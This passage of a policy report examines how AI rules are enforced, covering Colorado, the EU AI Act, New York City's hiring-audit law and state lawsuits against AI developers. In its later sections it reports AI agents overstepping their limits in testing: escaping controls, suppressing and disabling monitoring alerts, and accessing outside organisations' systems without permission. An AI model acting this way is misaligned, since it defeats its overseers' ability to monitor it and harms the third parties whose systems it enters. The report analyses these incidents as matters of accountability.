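They would also have to separate voluntary practices from those that other laws require. Suppose 100 companies had begun impact assessments by May 2026, and 70 still carried them out a year later. If other laws required 40 of the 70 to do so, then 30 of the 60 companies that were free to stop had continued, and the voluntary rate would be 50% rather than 70%.

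California makes this harder, because its rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new law. California's rules apply only to companies that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue or deal heavily in personal data, and only to systems that substantially replace human decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Smaller companies would therefore be the best ones to study. But the 2024 act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments, so the useful group may be small.

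Official figures will not settle the question, because the attorney general has to produce only two reports, and neither has to cover what companies do voluntarily. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed and how many companies it gave time to fix a violation, but that requirement lapses at the start of 2030.

### The public register that the EU kept

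The EU considered a similar cut but decided against it. Its AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, that normally count as high-risk. A provider that decides its system is an exception, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty but keeping the written assessment, as part of a package to simplify digital rules. Civil society groups objected. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to restore the registration duty and to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

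Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applicants, but describes it as a tool that merely prepares files for a recruiter. That description would probably be wrong, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

| Information | With registration | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists and who provides it | In the public database | In the provider's files, unless it advertises the system |
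| What the provider says it is for | In the public database | In the provider's files or its marketing |
| Why the provider thinks it is exempt | A short summary in the public database | In the provider's files |
| The full assessment | In the provider's files, for regulators on request | In the provider's files, for regulators on request |

Registration lets a rejected applicant or a rival vendor read the claimed exemption and complain to a regulator. Under the Commission's proposal, a regulator could still have asked for the assessment, but only if it already knew the system existed.

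The registration duty requires a company that claims an exemption to disclose that claim, which New York City's law on hiring software does not. But a company can still register a false claim, and a vendor that ignores the law will not appear in the database. The public also cannot see entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control.

### Employers who decide whether they are covered

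New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring software every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75.

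The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that says it gives a score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide that the rules don't apply to it, even if its recruiters almost never interview anyone with a low score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that posted nothing might not use such software, might have decided its software was not covered, or might have ignored the duty. If half of the 391 were covered, about 9% of the covered employers had published an audit.

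Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which a common rule of thumb flags possible discrimination. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for another 2024 study and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. The law left key terms unclear, including who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed. The companies that made, used and audited the software therefore decided much of what the law meant in practice.

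The city did little to correct them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

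This is strong evidence that a statute can produce very little disclosure. Local Law 144 resembles a company's own safety policy in that respect, because under both, the company first decides whether the rule applies to it, and outsiders rarely learn what it decided.

Better drafting could fix part of the problem. Colorado's October draft presumed that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its recommendation and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut this only with evidence. The Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow the presumption. New York could also copy the EU by making employers publish a short statement when they use hiring software they think is exempt.

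### Training data described in general terms

A law can also be clear about who must disclose but vague about how much. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. A developer could write that its data came from "publicly available websites and licensed sources", and an author could learn almost nothing from that about whether the data included her books.

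*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* attributes the weakness of data transparency laws to three gaps. Lawmakers often do not require the information that would serve their stated purpose, authorities do not check what companies publish, and the disclosures may not change what developers do or what the public understands. Compliance with AB 2013 is especially likely to go unchecked, because the law sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to review the summaries.

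The EU's template for the same kind of summary is more specific. It requires large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains from which they collected data, ranked by the amount of content. A newspaper could look for its own site in that list, but a novelist might not learn whether a particular book had been copied, because a single domain can hold thousands of books.

xAI challenged AB 2013 as well, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. California defended the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued. Colorado's agreement with xAI was therefore a choice by that state's attorney general, not an inevitable result of being sued.

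### Evidence from finance and pollution control

The closest parallel to Colorado's repeal comes from British company reporting. Britain required listed companies to report to investors every quarter from 2007 until November 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017) that fewer than 10% had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015.

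The British figure supports the prediction that companies will keep a practice after the law stops requiring it. But British companies had reported quarterly for seven years, so their staff had routines for it and their investors expected it. Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, and a company that had only drafted its first impact assessment would lose much less by stopping. The British figure also covers only about a year, so more companies could have stopped later.

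Karthik Balakrishnan, Mary Brooke Billings and colleagues studied a different loss of information in *Shaping Liquidity* (2014). When some brokerage firms closed their research departments, the companies their analysts had covered responded by giving investors more timely and informative earnings forecasts, which made their shares easier to trade. The closures were unrelated to the companies themselves, so this is good evidence that losing one source of information can lead a company to supply more itself.

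The companies filled that gap because investors reward information about earnings. A bank that publishes evidence of bias in its lending software helps rejected applicants, who can't reward it and might sue. The finance results therefore apply best to disclosures that customers or investors want, such as how reliable a product is, and least well to evidence of harm to other people.

Pollution control is closer to AI in this respect, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had told the federal government they would look for and report their own violations. These sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which suggests that public oversight strengthens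 private promises.

Short and Toffel could not assign inspections at random, so their causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from the brokerage closures. They also found that sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises. If the same holds in Colorado, the companies with the worst records of discrimination will be among the first to give up voluntary impact assessments.

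## Who has enforced a broken promise

Enforcing a broken safety promise requires a law or a contract. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have penalised an AI developer for breaking a published safety promise. But several American states have sued OpenAI, and California's suit in November was the first by a state over cyberattacks that the company's models carried out during testing.

### Who can sue, and what they have to prove

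| Route | Who can use it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty under SB 53 | Only California's Attorney General | A large developer broke the Act, for example by not following its own framework |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, applied to a misleading statement | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property because of the practice | The statement was likely to deceive the public; a private plaintiff must also show the loss |
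| Contract claim | A party to the contract, or an outsider the parties meant to benefit | A binding promise, a breach and, for damages, a loss |
| Whistleblower's complaint under SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or a specific, substantial danger |

A whistleblower's complaint does not enforce anything by itself. It gives a prosecutor a reason to investigate, and perhaps some of the evidence.

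Deception law punishes misleading statements, and a broken promise is not always misleading. A company that says it monitors every test when it doesn't has made a false statement, but if it says it will monitor every test and stops a year later, the original statement may have been honest. The plaintiff would then have to show that the company never meant it, or let people go on believing it after it was no longer true. Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping its pause commitment, so a deception claim over the change itself would be weak.

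The penalties are also hard to predict because a court has to decide what counts as a violation. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would carry the same maximum penalty as one violation of SB 53. A misleading blog post could count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, or as one for each of 100,000 readers, with a maximum of $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

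### An allegation under SB 53

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first such accusation against any company. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

No public enforcement action appears to have followed, and the Midas Project could not make Attorney General Rob Bonta bring one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the allegation is wrong or whether Bonta's office looked at it privately and decided not to act.

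### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack drew a much stronger response. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and within two weeks 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of the whole industry.

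Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. He sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

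The complaint makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is brought under SB 53. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes. California could therefore have invoked SB 53 indirectly, but news accounts of the complaint include no such allegation.

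SB 53 may have fitted the facts badly because its ban on false statements is narrower than the Unfair Competition Law's. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements on any business subject and does not require the state to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also calls the company's broader promises about safety and security deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites OpenAI's own publications as support. In October, for example, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and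 disable monitoring.

OpenAI had already admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That admission helps California, but the state still has to show that the assurances covered the tests that went wrong and that they were likely to mislead people.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement. California argues that OpenAI's testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

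OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem every major AI lab had found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. The first point may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

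The two sides also disagree about the investigation. In its complaint, the state dismisses OpenAI's replies to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. The state also alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, which, if true, would have weakened the whistleblower route as well. Bonta has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office.

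### Other states and contract claims

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices and another alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida's deception law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's limit.

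In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If OpenAI resumed training without those safeguards, Florida could cite the company's response against it.

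Contract claims have achieved less. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, first sued it for breach of contract, arguing that it had betrayed its founding aims. He later expanded his claims, and in 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, as The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. The Pentagon dispute produced no ruling on whether anyone had broken a usage limit.

Bonta also had his own agreement with OpenAI, the 2025 memorandum on its restructuring. Months before the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of advocacy groups asked him to check whether the company was complying with it, according to the Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition. Neither of the two claims he has brought is for breach of the memorandum. He may have seen no breach, or he may have preferred to sue under laws that let him seek penalties.

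### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same San Francisco court. They want an order banning the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one.

The nonprofits also use the Unfair Competition Law, but they rely mostly on what the companies have admitted about the dangers of AI. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they argue the companies are violating California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems. SB 53 also aims to promote safe frontier AI, so the suit may bring the Act's purpose before a court even though only the Attorney General can seek its penalties.

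As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That could be enough. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under this law because the association's staff spent time responding to the insurer's policy.

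Getting the order they want will be harder, because a judge would have to halt five companies' most advanced work over harm that has mostly not happened yet. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission can act without showing that a company broke a promise, because the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January.

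Officially, the Commission had only asked for information. It had sent each company two requests and received replies on 24 November, according to the French outlet KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

The inquiry into Anthropic concerns three incidents that the company itself disclosed. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a simulated environment, which gave Claude real internet access. Claude then accessed three organisations' systems without permission. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to Bloomberg.

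The companies may be able to rely on the AI Act's exemption for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission opens a case, it can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information as well as for the underlying failure. That would put pressure on a company that gave as little detail in its answers as California says OpenAI did.

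### What outsiders learned

| Route | What it has added to the public record | What is still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty | Nothing from a court case so far | Whether the Attorney General examined the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation |
| California's investigation and suit | OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Details of most of those incidents |
| The nonprofits' suit | Little, because it mainly collects public statements and known incidents | The companies' internal records |
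| Contract litigation | The Pentagon and Anthropic's private negotiations | Most contracts that never reach court |
| Whistleblowers under SB 53 | No enforcement case so far | Whether anyone has complained |
| European Commission | That it asked questions and received replies | The replies |

The most important new fact is the number of incidents, which was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But Bonta has described them as "80 known incidents" alongside an attack by hundreds of agents, which can make the incidents sound more alike than they were. International Business Times UK cautions that the figure counts cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

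More evidence could come out if the case continues, because California can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case early and leave much of the evidence private.

Without the lawsuits, the public would have depended mainly on the companies and on independent researchers. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

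### Does a public promise create extra liability?

A published promise can create liability that an internal one does not. If OpenAI had told only its own staff that it tested models under constant oversight, it would not have misled the public, and California would have a weaker case for deception. If it had told only one customer, that customer might have had a claim, but the Attorney General probably would not have heard about it.

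Staying silent about safety only partly protects a company. The nuisance claim, and the claim that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems, would remain even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. Plaintiffs can also use an internal policy as evidence that a company knew what precautions it needed and did not take them.

Deception law still gives companies a reason to be vague. A prosecutor can check "our staff watch every test in real time" against a company's records, but "we take security seriously" is hard to disprove, and courts often treat such statements as mere sales talk. A cautious lawyer would therefore replace the specific promise with the vague one, which is less useful to the public.

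Companies may also become more reluctant to admit risks. The nonprofits cite a November securities filing in which Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. California uses OpenAI's voluntary reports in a similar way. But shareholders could have sued Anthropic if it had left an important danger out of its filing, while OpenAI could have said less about its monitoring failures. The incentive to stay quiet is therefore strongest where no law requires disclosure.

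No one has yet measured how companies have responded. On 16 September, after Bonta had opened his investigation, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". So the investigation did not immediately silence the company. Researchers could check whether incident reports become shorter or vaguer after the November suit, but Zhu found companies weakening their commitments well before it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the lawsuit's effect.

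Regulators can reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that report their own failures. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, promptly disclose and fix their own violations and meet its other conditions. An attorney general could offer AI developers similar terms for incidents they report themselves, while still seeking full penalties for false assurances.
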